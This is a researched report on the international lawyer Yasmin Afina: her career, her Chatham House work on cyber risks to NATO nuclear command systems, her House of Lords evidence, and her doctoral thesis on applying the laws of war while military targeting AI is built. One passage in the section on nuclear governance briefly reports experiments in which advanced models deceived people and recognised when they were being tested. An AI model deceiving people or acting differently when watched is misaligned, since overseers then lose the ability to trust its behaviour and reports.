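# Yasmin Afina: international law training, Chatham House research and work at UNIDIR

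## Legal education, posts and collaborators

Yasmin Afina is an international lawyer who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) and what the laws of war require of the people who build and use it. She is a researcher in the Security and Technology Programme of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. Before that, she spent several years at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, where she wrote about nuclear weapons and AI. According to her UNIDIR staff biography, *Yasmin Afina*, she has published more than 20 research papers, opinion pieces and commentaries, and her past interests include outer space security, neurotechnology, quantum technologies and cyber security. She speaks English, French and Indonesian.

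Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, dates from 1920 and belongs to no government or party. Its researchers publish papers and bring officials, academics and company staff together, often in private. Many people know it best for the Chatham House Rule, which lets people at a meeting repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Some of Afina's evidence comes from meetings held under this rule. In her doctoral thesis, *Combat Code Compliance*, Afina (2024) reports that a state then at war had voiced worries about its adversary's use of AI. She leaves the state unnamed because the rule applied.

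The UN set up UNIDIR in 1980 to carry out independent research on disarmament. A UN report on the institute's work in 2018 lists four services it offers to governments, UN bodies and researchers: promoting knowledge, generating ideas, facilitating dialogue and providing advice. Afina's programme provides these services for digital technology. According to UNIDIR's *Security and Technology*, its subjects include cyber security, AI, uncrewed systems and lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). LAWS are weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on a definition.

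### The laws of war and military command

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It binds both sides, whichever started the war. Its main sources are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols, and customary rules, which arise from long and accepted practice and bind even states that have not signed a treaty.

Three IHL rules govern attacks. Distinction requires an attacker to tell civilians and civilian objects from military targets, and to aim only at the military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to take the feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking what the target is. For example, before attacking a road bridge that an army's supply trucks share with commuters, a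 commander must establish whether its military use makes it a lawful target. If it does, the commander must weigh the expected civilian deaths against the value of cutting the supply line, and must consider striking when the road is empty.

People, like bridges, can be hard to classify. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack, but the treaties do not define direct participation. Afina sets out guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has three tests that must all be met: the effect of the person's act, a direct causal link between the act and the harm, and an intent to support one side to the detriment of the other. In case of doubt, the law presumes that the person is a protected civilian. Applying these rules requires judgments about meaning and purpose, and much of Afina's later work concerns what happens when software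 helps make them.

Command, control and communication (C3) covers the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders receive information and send orders. It includes, for example, a radar screen, an encrypted radio link and a rule that two officers must confirm an order. Nuclear C3 is the part used for nuclear weapons, from the satellites that detect missile launches to the channel that carries a leader's order to a submarine. A fault there can bring a false warning to a leader who has minutes to decide, or stop a genuine order from arriving.

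### Education

Afina began an LLB, the standard English undergraduate law degree, at the University of Essex in September 2013. She also holds a French bachelor of laws and a *maîtrise*, a postgraduate degree, in international law from the Université Toulouse I Capitole. Her biographies give no dates for the Toulouse degrees, but she most likely earned them in the four years between arriving at Essex and starting her master's in Geneva.

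Afina's interest in military AI dates from the same period. She recalls first encountering the subject in the summer of 2016 and already thinking about the scope of her thesis in 2017. Diplomats had by then been discussing LAWS for several years, and she recalls that the debate was still largely about whether to ban them.

In 2017–18 she took an LLM, a one-year master's degree in law, at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights. The academy picked her and two classmates, Guillem Puri Plana and Noa Schreuer, for its team at the 2018 Jean-Pictet Competition, a week of role-play in which students apply IHL to an invented war. Geneva Academy (2017) reported that the organisers chose 48 teams from 86 applications. The final rounds took place in Ohrid, in what is now North Macedonia, from 24 to 31 March 2018, and Afina's team reached the semi-finals.

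The format requires students to argue positions they may not share. During the week, according to Geneva Academy (2018), the three acted as an armed group, as ICRC delegates negotiating access to territory held by such a group, as a justice ministry, as members of a fact-finding commission, and as judge, prosecutor and defence. Afina said afterwards that they had learned things they could not otherwise have learned in so short a time. Their coach, George Dvaladze, had described the competition as a chance to "take the law out of the books". Six years later, Afina used the same phrase at the end of her thesis to describe her plans for future research, and called it an ode to the competition.

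She returned to Essex in 2019 as a doctoral student, with the university's humanities doctoral scholarship. The scholarship ran until 2022, according to her University of Essex student profile, *Yasmin Afina*. She writes in her thesis acknowledgements that the support meant a good deal to her as a young woman of colour from the Global South in what she calls a largely Western, male-dominated field. The thesis, on applying IHL during the development of AI for military targeting, took about five and a half years.

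Her topic changed during that time from algorithmic bias (systematic skew in a program's results) to the broader question of whether such systems are reliable enough to be lawful, and finally to their development before deployment. The title page of the thesis is dated November 2024, but the copy in the Essex repository cites material she consulted in June 2025, so she was still revising the text more than six months later.

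### Posts at the UN and Chatham House

Afina began her career in the UN system and has since returned to UNIDIR, where she works now. The author notes to a 2020 paper by Afina, Inverarity and Unal on cyber risks to NATO's nuclear weapon systems list her as a former employee of both UNIDIR and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The notes do not date those jobs. She was a student in Geneva in the spring of 2018 and had a post at Chatham House a year later, so she most likely did at least some of this work in the months between.

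She joined Chatham House's International Security Programme as a research assistant in April 2019. She started her doctorate the same year and pursued it alongside the job. According to the University of Essex, her early work at Chatham House covered nuclear weapons systems, military assets in space, international law, and emerging technologies including cyber and AI. She was still a research assistant when the NATO paper came out in 2020.

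When Afina gave evidence to the House of Lords on 30 March 2023, the transcript listed her as a research associate at Chatham House (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, 2023). She later became a research fellow there and led the institute's work on AI policy. UNIDIR's biography mentions the fellowship and the Lords evidence in one sentence, so a reader could easily conclude that she testified as a fellow. The dated transcript is more reliable, so unless the clerks had an old title, she was promoted after the hearing.

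Afina must have moved to UNIDIR between the end of March 2023 and 11 November 2024. Her thesis cites two reports she wrote for the institute in 2024, one on regional consultations about military AI and one on national AI strategies for defence, and she records consulting both on that November date. She probably moved well before then, since the regional consultations also took place in 2024. She had not yet finished her doctorate. The University of Giessen's *Yasmin Afina*, an undated biography from this period, lists her as both a UNIDIR researcher and a doctoral researcher at Essex.

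Chatham House now prints Afina's UNIDIR title on articles she wrote while on its own staff, so publication dates are a better guide than bylines to where she worked when she wrote them. "Rage Against the Algorithm", a warning about overestimating military AI, appeared in August 2020, and "Intelligence is dead: long live Artificial Intelligence" in July 2022, both while she was at Chatham House.

Afina's posts also helped with her thesis research. Alongside her reading, she relied on informal conversations with military officers, legal advisers, technologists, company representatives and diplomats, many of whom she knew through work. She also attended the 2023 and 2024 summits of REAIM, a series on responsible AI in the military domain that the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea began in 2023. A full-time doctoral student would struggle to get such access, but readers cannot check what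 she learned in private conversations or under the Chatham House Rule.

In its staff biography, the most recent account of her position, UNIDIR now calls her Dr Yasmin Afina and gives her title as Researcher in the Security and Technology Programme. HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, also lists her as an expert for GC REAIM, the global commission on responsible military AI, a role connected with the summits.

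### Supervisors and colleagues

Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray, who supervised the doctorate, were already working on its subject when she began in 2019. That year, they and the American legal scholar Ashley Deeks published "Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States", which appears in her bibliography. Lubell was one of three specialists in international law at the House of Lords committee's first evidence session, according to Drone Wars UK's *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems* (2023), and Afina spoke at the second. She credits both supervisors with teaching her to challenge her own assumptions.

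Her co-authors at Chatham House had backgrounds outside law. Beyza Unal, a senior research fellow, specialised in nuclear and cyber policy, including the cyber security of nuclear weapons systems and critical national infrastructure. She had earlier worked in a strategic analysis branch of NATO and brought that inside knowledge of the alliance to the 2020 paper. Calum Inverarity, a research analyst and coordinator of the International Security Programme, worked mainly on preventing and resolving conflicts and had a master's degree in that field from the University of Amsterdam. Patricia Lewis then directed the programme, to which all three belonged.

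Giacomo Persi Paoli heads the Security and Technology Programme at UNIDIR, where Afina's colleagues include specialists in AI, cyber security and autonomous weapons.

Some of these people were probably also mentors. In her acknowledgements, Afina thanks six people, by first name only, for their "mentorship and friendship". Three of the names, Beyza, Patricia and Giacomo, match Unal, Lewis and Persi Paoli, and a Calum appears among the friends and colleagues she thanks next. The match is very likely right given where she had worked, but it is inferred from first names.

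## Research at Chatham House on nuclear command systems and AI policy

NATO relies on the United States and the United Kingdom for its nuclear weapons. In 2020, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey together hosted an estimated 150 American nuclear bombs. In *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO’s Command, Control and Communication Systems* (2020), Afina, Inverarity and Unal ask how well the alliance protects the C3 systems that connect such weapons to the people who command them. Unal and Patricia Lewis had already identified at least 13 areas of nuclear weapons systems where technology was vulnerable to cyberattack. Little public research existed on NATO's C3 because governments classify most of the details.

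The three authors argue that NATO cannot accept a high level of cyber risk to nuclear C3. A leader who mistook a fault for the start of an attack could begin a war. A suspected intrusion can also weaken deterrence, because the government can no longer be sure that its weapons will respond to orders, and an adversary who learns of this doubt has less to fear. In October 2010, a US Air Force base reportedly lost contact with 50 intercontinental nuclear missiles after vibration and heat dislodged a circuit card. At a moment of high tension, a government without clear procedures might have mistaken the same fault for sabotage.

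Experts disagree about how likely a deliberate attack is. An attacker would have to understand a secret and complicated system, get past its backups, and revise the malicious software whenever the defenders changed their settings. Few have the money, time and skill to do this. Afina and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties. They also acknowledge that most of their open sources date from the Cold War, that some lack official verification, and that outsiders cannot know how many reported cyberattacks put nuclear C3 in real danger. Their evidence makes a good case for precaution, but it cannot be used to estimate the likelihood of an attack.

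They discuss AI mainly as a problem of data integrity, or protection against tampering. A machine learning program finds patterns in examples, so anyone who corrupts the examples can also corrupt the results that commanders rely on. In 2020, they wrote, AI played no part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but armed forces were slowly adding it to other parts of military decision-making. Their conclusion, which Chatham House also published as a web page, adds that automated tools could find weaknesses in critical systems, and that modelling and data analysis could inform leaders who have to decide quickly. However, leaders in a hurry are also the least able to check whether a program's output rests on corrupted data.

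### Shared equipment, escalation and the law

Armed forces often use the same satellites, radars and transmitters for conventional and nuclear operations, which specialists call entanglement. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar whose work the Chatham House research draws on, describes two ways this could turn a conventional war nuclear. Suppose one country disables another's early-warning satellite to protect its own conventional missiles. The victim may take the loss as preparation for a nuclear strike and respond to it as such. It may also fear losing the ability to destroy its opponent's nuclear weapons, and act before that happens. A cyberattack adds doubt because the victim may not know who carried it out, why, or how soon the system will recover.

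Afina and colleagues accept the danger but object that Acton's cases assume governments already set on escalation. "Escalation is a choice", they write, and a state's survival may not always depend on the survival of its nuclear forces. This correction is fair but not very comforting, because the hurried leaders the paper describes, working with unreliable information, are likely to choose badly.

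The legal problem comes from equipment that armed forces share with civilians. Satellite navigation guides weapons, but civilian infrastructure also depends on it, for example for accurate timing. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may target such a system only if doing so offers a definite military advantage at the time. The paper warns that an attack on satellite navigation might break this rule because of its civilian uses. It also cites a less restrictive view from the first *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber warfare. The manual classifies equipment with both civilian and military uses as a military objective. If this view is right, the harm to civilians matters mainly under the rule of proportionality.

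Proportionality is hard to apply when the attacker cannot foresee the damage. An intruder who means only to change a computer's settings might cause it to overheat and break. The authors think it almost impossible to ensure that the effects of a cyberattack on shared equipment stay within the law, although some civilian damage may be lawful if it is proportionate. They also ask how far a government must go to protect a satellite on which both its civilians and its armed forces depend. IHL applies only during an armed conflict, and a minor cyber operation outside a wider war may not amount to one.

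Their main advice to NATO is to set priorities. The alliance cannot defend everything equally, so it should decide which equipment is too important to put at any risk and where it could tolerate more. They want security built into new systems from the design stage, training for staff at every level, and less dependence on Soviet-era equipment. They also suggest that NATO study how adversaries think about command and control, and work out what would count as a cyberattack on C3 and how members could lawfully respond. They want governments to publish what they safely can, because underestimating the danger ("false confidence") could contribute to accidental nuclear use, while overestimating it ("false stress") could lead to excessive fear and overspending.

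### A simulated dogfight and the problem of hype

A month later, Afina wrote about false confidence in AI itself. The US military research agency DARPA had just held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which an algorithm flying a simulated F-16 fighter beat a US Air Force pilot 5–0. The agency's deputy director said that such tools were ready for weapons designers to use. In *Rage Against the Algorithm*, Afina (2020) gave three reasons why the result did not show that AI was ready for combat.

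Her first reason is that the simulation was much simpler than a battle. The algorithm had full information about its surroundings and had trained repeatedly on the rules of the contest, whereas real combat involves bad weather, poor visibility and unpredictable enemies. She compares it with a Google Health program that was developed to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in scans. The program was trained on high-quality images and was more than 90 per cent accurate in the laboratory. In real use, it rejected more than a fifth of scans as too poor to assess, and screening took at least as much time and money as before. The program at least failed safely by rejecting poor images, whereas a weapon that misreads one might fire.

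Hardware is another limit. An aircraft without a pilot can accelerate harder than a human body could bear, but the strain may damage the sensors its algorithm depends on. An enemy can also disrupt the aircraft's computers with electronic interference.

Afina considers legal compliance perhaps the greatest obstacle. DARPA tested whether the algorithm could control the aircraft and defeat an opponent, but the trial did not show that it could tell a civilian from a combatant, weigh the expected civilian harm or abort an unlawful attack. She concludes that developers must build IHL into such systems from the start and address the black box problem, in which people cannot follow how a model gets from input to output. Otherwise, investigators could struggle to establish why an unlawful strike took place. Her doctoral thesis develops both points.

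Afina overstates one technical point. She writes that developers would need to program every eventuality, but a trained algorithm can respond to situations that nobody programmed. It is harder to know whether it will respond well. DARPA has also moved beyond simulation since she wrote. In 2023, it and the US Air Force flew a modified F-16 under AI control, with safety pilots aboard, against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The flights addressed some of her doubts about simulation and hardware, but not her legal ones.

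In 2022, a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Afina (2022) argued in *Intelligence is dead* that such stories do harm because they encourage people to trust unreliable systems and lead policymakers to ask the wrong questions. For example, policymakers ask whether a robot can bear legal responsibility when they should be asking whether its developers are criminally responsible for a fatal accident.

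She also objects that exaggerated stories set the threshold for concern too high. China, for example, had said that LAWS should mean fully autonomous lethal systems. That definition leaves out software that gathers intelligence or informs a decision to kill, even though most military investment in AI will probably go to systems other than LAWS. Afina fears that governments and companies will use high thresholds to avoid scrutiny. They may also set up opaque ethics procedures that change little, which she calls compliance washing.

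She lists harms that already deserved attention, including biased text, disinformation and the decline of indigenous languages as models trained mainly in English become more common. Her evidence is uneven. She supports the claim about bias with findings that English text from the internet overrepresents white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views, but describes language loss as under-researched. Her remedies include clear information about a system's limits, open ways to check developers' claims, and technical education for policymakers.

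### Evidence to the House of Lords

Afina made a similar case to Parliament in March 2023, when she asked the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee to look beyond autonomous weapons to software used throughout military targeting (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). When Lord Browne asked whether the inquiry should cover "lethality-enabling" systems, she agreed and gave the example of a US National Security Agency program. It had used mobile phone data, including locations and call logs, to look for al-Qaeda couriers, and had wrongly identified an Al Jazeera journalist as one. Although the program was not a weapon, an attack on the journalist would have violated IHL.

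Lord Browne also asked whether existing law was sufficient. Afina answered that IHL covers all forms of warfare, including future ones, and that talking about gaps in the law might encourage people to exploit them. She thought states should clarify how the rules apply, and warned that a new treaty would be very hard to negotiate. Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, who gave evidence alongside her, put more weight on prohibition. He reported a growing understanding that states should ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL.

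Afina said human control may be necessary in a densely populated area, but that human limitations may make a lawful result less likely where events move very fast. She did not ask for human approval of every action. Designers could help by building the right checks into the interface. One technology company had told her about targeting software that freezes until an operator confirms whether a target is lawful. Such a check works only if the operator thinks before answering. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the same session that a human supervisor might not be enough because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

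The sharpest exchange was about the pace of AI development. Elon Musk and others had just called for a six-month pause on advanced AI. Afina thought six months was far too short to produce safety standards that specialists had sought for years, but she saw value in "slow AI", which would leave time for testing and legal advice. The chair, Lord Lisvane, called it "pie in the sky" because developers had no interest in slowing down. She replied that legal liability and damage to their reputations could give them a reason to, and that regulation could help, but he was not persuaded.

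Her one recommendation to the government was to promote compliance by design, which means building legal requirements into an AI system during data collection, design and testing.

The committee published its report in December 2023, and some of its recommendations resemble Afina's evidence. *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) quotes a call for human control at every stage from design to deployment. It also quotes a call for effective Article 36 reviews of systems that continue to learn after deployment. These reviews are the legal checks that states must make on new weapons. Afina had told the committee that one review was not enough for systems that keep changing, and had proposed constant monitoring and audits.

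This is weak evidence of influence, however. According to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), the committee heard 35 witnesses, and several made similar points. Boulanin also discussed new reviews for systems that learn. A UK Parliament transcript shows that Noam Lubell, Afina's thesis supervisor, pointed the committee to the earlier stages of targeting.

The committee went further on nuclear C3 than Afina, Inverarity and Unal had in their 2020 NATO paper. In its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), it urged the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in these systems, for reasons including corrupted training data and the risk of accidental escalation. The NATO paper had described the same dangers but still allowed for AI as an aid to quick decisions.

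### Nuclear governance as a model for AI

In June 2023, Afina and Lewis (2023) rejected the idea of an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Some industry leaders and scientists had compared the threat from AI with that of nuclear war the month before. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, were among those who proposed such an agency. The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects civilian sites to check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them.

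They began by noting that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, and that fear of nuclear war had helped governments agree on controls. For AI, they wrote, there was "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk". They did not dismiss the possibility, but wanted researchers to gather evidence step by step. They also worried that speculation was distracting the public from harm to ethnic minorities, people in developing countries and other vulnerable groups.

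Since then, researchers have documented deceptive behaviour by advanced models in experiments and found that some models can recognise when they are being tested. Neither finding shows how likely a catastrophe is, but the concern no longer rests only on hypothetical cases.

Afina and Lewis's second argument is that IAEA-style inspection would not work for AI because inspectors would have no equivalent of nuclear material to measure. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Governments can restrict access to these, and inspectors can discover secret work from tiny traces. AI, by contrast, is mostly software with uses throughout society, and anyone can copy a model that its developer releases openly.

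Advanced AI depends on one physical input, specialised computer chips. Afina had told the Lords three months earlier that only a handful of companies had the computing power for the most advanced research. She and Lewis mention the need for supercomputers in the article, but give it little weight because so many people use the resulting products. However, training a powerful model is different from using one. Inspectors might be able to monitor the few data centres capable of training the next chatbot, even though they could never find every copy of an existing one.

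Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controls on chips, whose concentrated supply chain gives governments a point of control. Hatz also notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that chip controls lose force once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), because others can then run the model without training it.

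Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence for thinking about rivalry between states. It also provides warnings such as the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under international control, which failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Past proposals on that scale also make it easier to discuss ambitious ones for AI. Hatz also considers it useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI, and by that standard Afina and Lewis were using the analogy even as they criticised it. Most of the reviewed analyses of an "IAEA for AI" share Afina and Lewis's doubts about copying the agency.

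As an alternative, Afina and Lewis suggest the US Food and Drug Administration's approach of staged release, risk assessments and audits. Afina had also described this approach to the Lords, adding that a regulator could phase out a product that proved harmful. The approach suits a product that one company controls, but it is harder to apply to openly released software because no regulator can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

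Afina and Lewis wanted an international body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created something close to this, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess research on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. The body Afina and Lewis had imagined would also assist negotiations and carry out its own long-term research.

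## The doctoral thesis on applying the laws of war while targeting AI is being built

In the thesis *Combat Code Compliance*, Afina asks what IHL requires while people are still choosing a military AI system's data, writing its code and testing it. Much legal writing about military AI is instead about whether armed forces may use a finished system. The thesis is dated November 2024, and Afina deposited it in the Essex repository on 25 July 2025.

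Her thesis is about military targeting, the process of finding, identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Because this process includes intelligence work before an attack, the thesis covers both weapons and decision support systems, which advise a commander but do not fire. She draws on desk research in law, computing and policy, and on what she learned from her professional contacts. She aims to describe existing law rather than what the law should be.

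Before settling on development, Afina framed the project around reliability, a word that engineers, officers and lawyers use differently. An engineer may mean that a machine works, or that it still works in part after a fault. An officer may mean that the mission succeeds, and a lawyer may mean that the system meets the minimum legal standard. She found the idea useful for connecting these fields but dropped it as her frame because arguments over its definition would have crowded out the legal questions.

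Afina organises the thesis around compliance by design, the approach she had recommended to the House of Lords. Its legal basis includes Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to check new weapons, and the duty in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. She reasons that if a system can comply in battle only because its developers took certain steps, the law is relevant to those steps too.

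### Accurate data as a legal precaution

Afina first asks whether a model's training examples are accurate and up to date. Some Russian commanders reportedly invaded Ukraine in 2022 with maps from 1969, which lacked housing and reservoirs built around Kharkiv in the 1970s. Software trained on such maps could direct fire at homes its developers did not know existed.

Data can also be unreliable when people dispute the facts. In May 2021, Israel destroyed a tower in Gaza that housed the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. Israel said Hamas military intelligence had operated there, but the journalists said they had seen no sign of it, and Afina notes that Israel had not produced evidence. If Israel trained a decision support system on its own record of the strike, the system would learn the official justification. It could reflect the disagreement only if someone had recorded that too. Whoever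 labels the data can therefore influence later legal assessments.

The rule of precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. It also places duties on those who plan or decide on an attack, including when they choose their weapons. In its commentary, the ICRC interprets "military operations" broadly, to include activities that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. Afina extends the duty further, arguing that if planners will depend on software, the people who train and test it must also take precautions.

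A state would have to make its contractors correct errors in training data and keep the data accurate. It need only take feasible precautions, which many states understand as those that are practically possible in the circumstances. Checking data is slow and expensive, but a state might break the law if it deliberately skipped feasible checks. It might not if some errors remained after it had done everything it reasonably could.

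This is a sensible policy, but it is less certain that it reflects existing law. An engineer who labels images in peacetime is not planning an attack and may not know of any war in which the software will be used. The duty to ensure respect for IHL fits better because it applies in all circumstances, although it does not specify what a developer must check.

### Unfamiliar places and indirect evidence

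Accurate data can still omit people and places that a system will encounter, a problem Afina connects to the rule of distinction. A drone's software might mistake Bedouin tents for a makeshift command post if its developers never trained it on such tents. It might also classify gunfire at a Yemeni wedding as the start of a battle, or fail to recognize a surrender because the fighter used a local expression.

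Biased data adds to the danger. Lauren Rhue, whose research Afina cites, found that facial analysis software from Face++ and Microsoft tended to read more negative emotions in Black faces than in white ones. A system that looked for hostile intent in faces could make the same error about someone trying to surrender. Collecting more data does not necessarily help. Abeba Birhane and colleagues found that as training sets grew, the probability that models would label images of men as criminal rose by 65 per cent for Black men and 69 per cent for Latino men.

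Members of armed groups often wear no uniform, so analysts look for indirect signs of membership, which Afina calls proxy data. One example is the phone records that the US National Security Agency searched to find al-Qaeda couriers. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons could not tell fighters from civilians without physical markings. Afina replies that proxies could help them do so. Social scientists already study membership in this way. Paul Gill and John Horgan, for example, used 39 variables to profile members of the Provisional IRA. Afina concludes that using proxy data is not unlawful in itself, and that the test is whether the whole system can respect distinction.

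She also argues that the rule of precautions may sometimes require proxies. Researchers have made image recognition software misread stop signs by putting stickers on them. An enemy might similarly alter the red cross on a hospital so that a drone failed to recognise it. Software that also used the traffic outside as a proxy might still identify the hospital. Afina acknowledges, however, that heavy traffic can also indicate a military post, and that an enemy can fake proxies too.

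Afina uses the Al-Amiriyyah air-raid shelter in Baghdad as a cautionary example. The United States bombed it in 1991, believing it was a military command centre. American officials cited intercepted communications and images of military vehicles, and the building had barbed wire and protection against electromagnetic pulses. But signs in Arabic and English marked it as a shelter, and a nursery school, a supermarket and a mosque stood nearby. Afina argues that the planners should have sought other sources, such as people on the ground. She suggests that big data could help prevent such mistakes. That would work only if analysts also looked for evidence against an attack, since the planners already had several kinds of data that seemed to support one.

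Some proxies are weak even when they are accurate. Afina reports from consultations she attended in Santiago in 2024 that Latin American states generally regard people below the poverty line as more likely to belong to an armed group. Even if this is true, the vast majority of poor people do not belong to one.

### Identifying targets positively

Afina argues that developers should program target recognition software to identify only lawful targets, and to treat everyone and everything else as protected. This follows the structure of IHL, which defines civilians as people who do not meet the criteria for a target and presumes protection in case of doubt. She would also set the confidence threshold as high as possible. Software with a threshold above 90 per cent tends to miss more real targets, but she accepts this because a missed target usually means no attack takes place, while a false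 alarm could kill someone the law protects.

A high accuracy figure can mislead when fighters are rare. The following example is this report's, not Afina's. Suppose 100 fighters live among 100,000 people in a city, and a classifier identifies 99 per cent of the fighters but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Others | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People in the city | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
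| People flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 people flagged, or about 9 per cent, are fighters. If developers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, about half the people flagged would still not be fighters. If 10,000 of the 100,000 people were fighters, about 92 per cent of those flagged by the original classifier would be fighters.

A commander who knew only that the classifier was "99 per cent accurate" might treat a flag as near proof. Afina warns of a similar mistake, in which a commander completely trusts a system that tests have shown can be at most 80 per cent certain.

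Testers can measure false alarms only by running the software on people who are not targets, and those false alarms matter most in a city. This weakens Afina's suggestion that positive identification would save resources because developers could concentrate on the features of targets and would not have to assess those of non-targets.

### Software that targets people

The ICRC wants states to rule out the use of autonomous weapons against people. Afina asks whether IHL already forbids developing machine learning for this purpose, and generally answers no.

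Developers would have to express social judgments as numbers, such as how strongly a person's movements suggest membership of an armed group, and Afina accepts that some of these judgments may be impossible to quantify accurately. But commanders make assumptions too, and some assumptions protect people. For example, developers could have a system treat anyone lying flat on the ground as *hors de combat*, the legal term for fighters protected from attack because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. Assuming that men of a certain age are more likely to be fighters is more troubling, and Afina recalls that Bosnian Serb forces profiled men of military age at Srebrenica. In her view, legality depends on the particular assumption, how developers test it and how commanders use the result.

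She adds that IHL treats people and objects in much the same way. Proportionality and precautions apply to attacks on both. A civilian who joins the fighting and a bridge that an army starts to use can each become a lawful target for a limited time. The comparison holds for the legal tests, but it understates how much harder they are to apply to people, who can surrender.

Afina accepts that a treaty ban would be legally justified for systems that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, and for systems designed specifically to harm civilians or fighters who are *hors de combat*. This is a small concession to campaigners, because IHL already prohibits both kinds of harm.

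### What developers answer for

Afina shows that the term "the developer" covers people who collect and label data, design the software, train it and test it, though diplomats often use it as if one person built the whole system. Some of these people work for defence ministries, some work for contractors, and others publish open-source code without knowing that an armed force will use it. Google supplied tools from TensorFlow, its software library, for Project Maven, a US programme to recognise objects in military imagery.

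In Afina's view, states remain responsible for implementing IHL and must pass the necessary requirements on to developers, for example through contracts. She is most specific about what developers should disclose. If a facial recognition program performs worse on women and people of colour, its developers should tell the armed forces that will use it, because a commander who does not know about the weakness cannot take precautions against it. She also considers how due diligence, the care a state should take over the work of others, could improve compliance.

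Afina raised the question of developers' criminal responsibility in 2022. In her thesis, she says the law on it badly needs clarification but treats a full answer as beyond her scope.

### Why one Article 36 review is not enough

An Article 36 review determines whether using a weapon would be unlawful in all circumstances, as with blinding lasers for states that have joined the treaty against them, or only in some. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I and does not accept Article 36 as customary law, but it reviews new weapons under its own policies.

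Article 36 covers weapons and means or methods of warfare, so some targeting software may fall outside it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, similarly distinguishes autonomous weapons, which apply force and are therefore governed by the law of weapons, from decision support systems, which only inform a human decision. A state could therefore review a drone without reviewing the software that recommended its target. Afina asks whether such software should undergo some form of legal review even if Article 36 does not cover it.

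A review can also go out of date as a system learns from new data or is used in new conditions. Afina had made this point to the Lords, and in the thesis she connects her call for repeated reviews to the duty to ensure respect for IHL.

She describes AI programs as ever-evolving by nature, which is too broad because many models stop learning once their developers release them. Her case for repeated review still holds for these models because the conditions around them change. If most of the fighters left the city in the example above, the share of false alarms would rise even though nobody had changed the classifier.

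### Error, black boxes and the duty to investigate

International humanitarian law sets no minimum percentage for accuracy. Afina relies instead on a standard of what is feasible and reasonable, given the confusion of war and the limits of the available data. She therefore accepts that an attack based on a mistaken identification is not always unlawful.

In 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, killing three people and injuring about 15. The prosecutor's office at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided not to open an investigation because the aircrew and the senior leaders involved had received wrong information. Afina suggests that the same reasoning could apply to a commander who relies on a false alarm from software, if people took feasible steps to check it.

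Black boxes make such checks harder, because a commander can compare the result with other intelligence but cannot examine how the system reached it. Investigators would face the same difficulty after an unlawful strike, as Afina had pointed out in "Rage Against the Algorithm". Using several sources may reduce the effect of any one bias, but she notes that it can also make an error harder to trace.

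Supporters of a ban fear that nobody would be accountable for such an error. Afina, who had warned the Lords against talk of gaps in the law, replies that IHL obliges states to investigate. This answers the legal objection better than the practical one, because a state can investigate and still not discover why the software failed. If everyone involved had also taken reasonable precautions, the victims might get neither an explanation nor a conviction. Afina's recommendation that developers document known assumptions and limits would help investigators, but it would not explain a particular output.

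### The case for prohibition

Afina assumes in the thesis that armed forces will build targeting AI in any case and that people will remain involved in its development and use. If the first assumption is right, there is good reason to make the systems as lawful as possible. She sets aside arguments from human dignity and the Martens Clause, which makes humanity and public conscience a minimum standard where no treaty applies.

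Supporters of prohibitions include Human Rights Watch, the Holy See and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 180 organisations. They argue that a decision to kill requires human qualities. A soldier can recognise another person's intentions and choose not to shoot, while a machine compares sensor data with a profile. On the dignity argument, killing this way would be wrong even if the machine never misidentified anyone. Supporters also cite the International Court of Justice, which called the Martens Clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology".

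Afina calls some of these arguments compelling. She excludes them because most of the debate concerns the use of weapons, while she studies their development, and because states seem to be moving towards agreement on keeping some human control. She considers humanity only where it affects how people work with machines, such as when they trust a result too readily.

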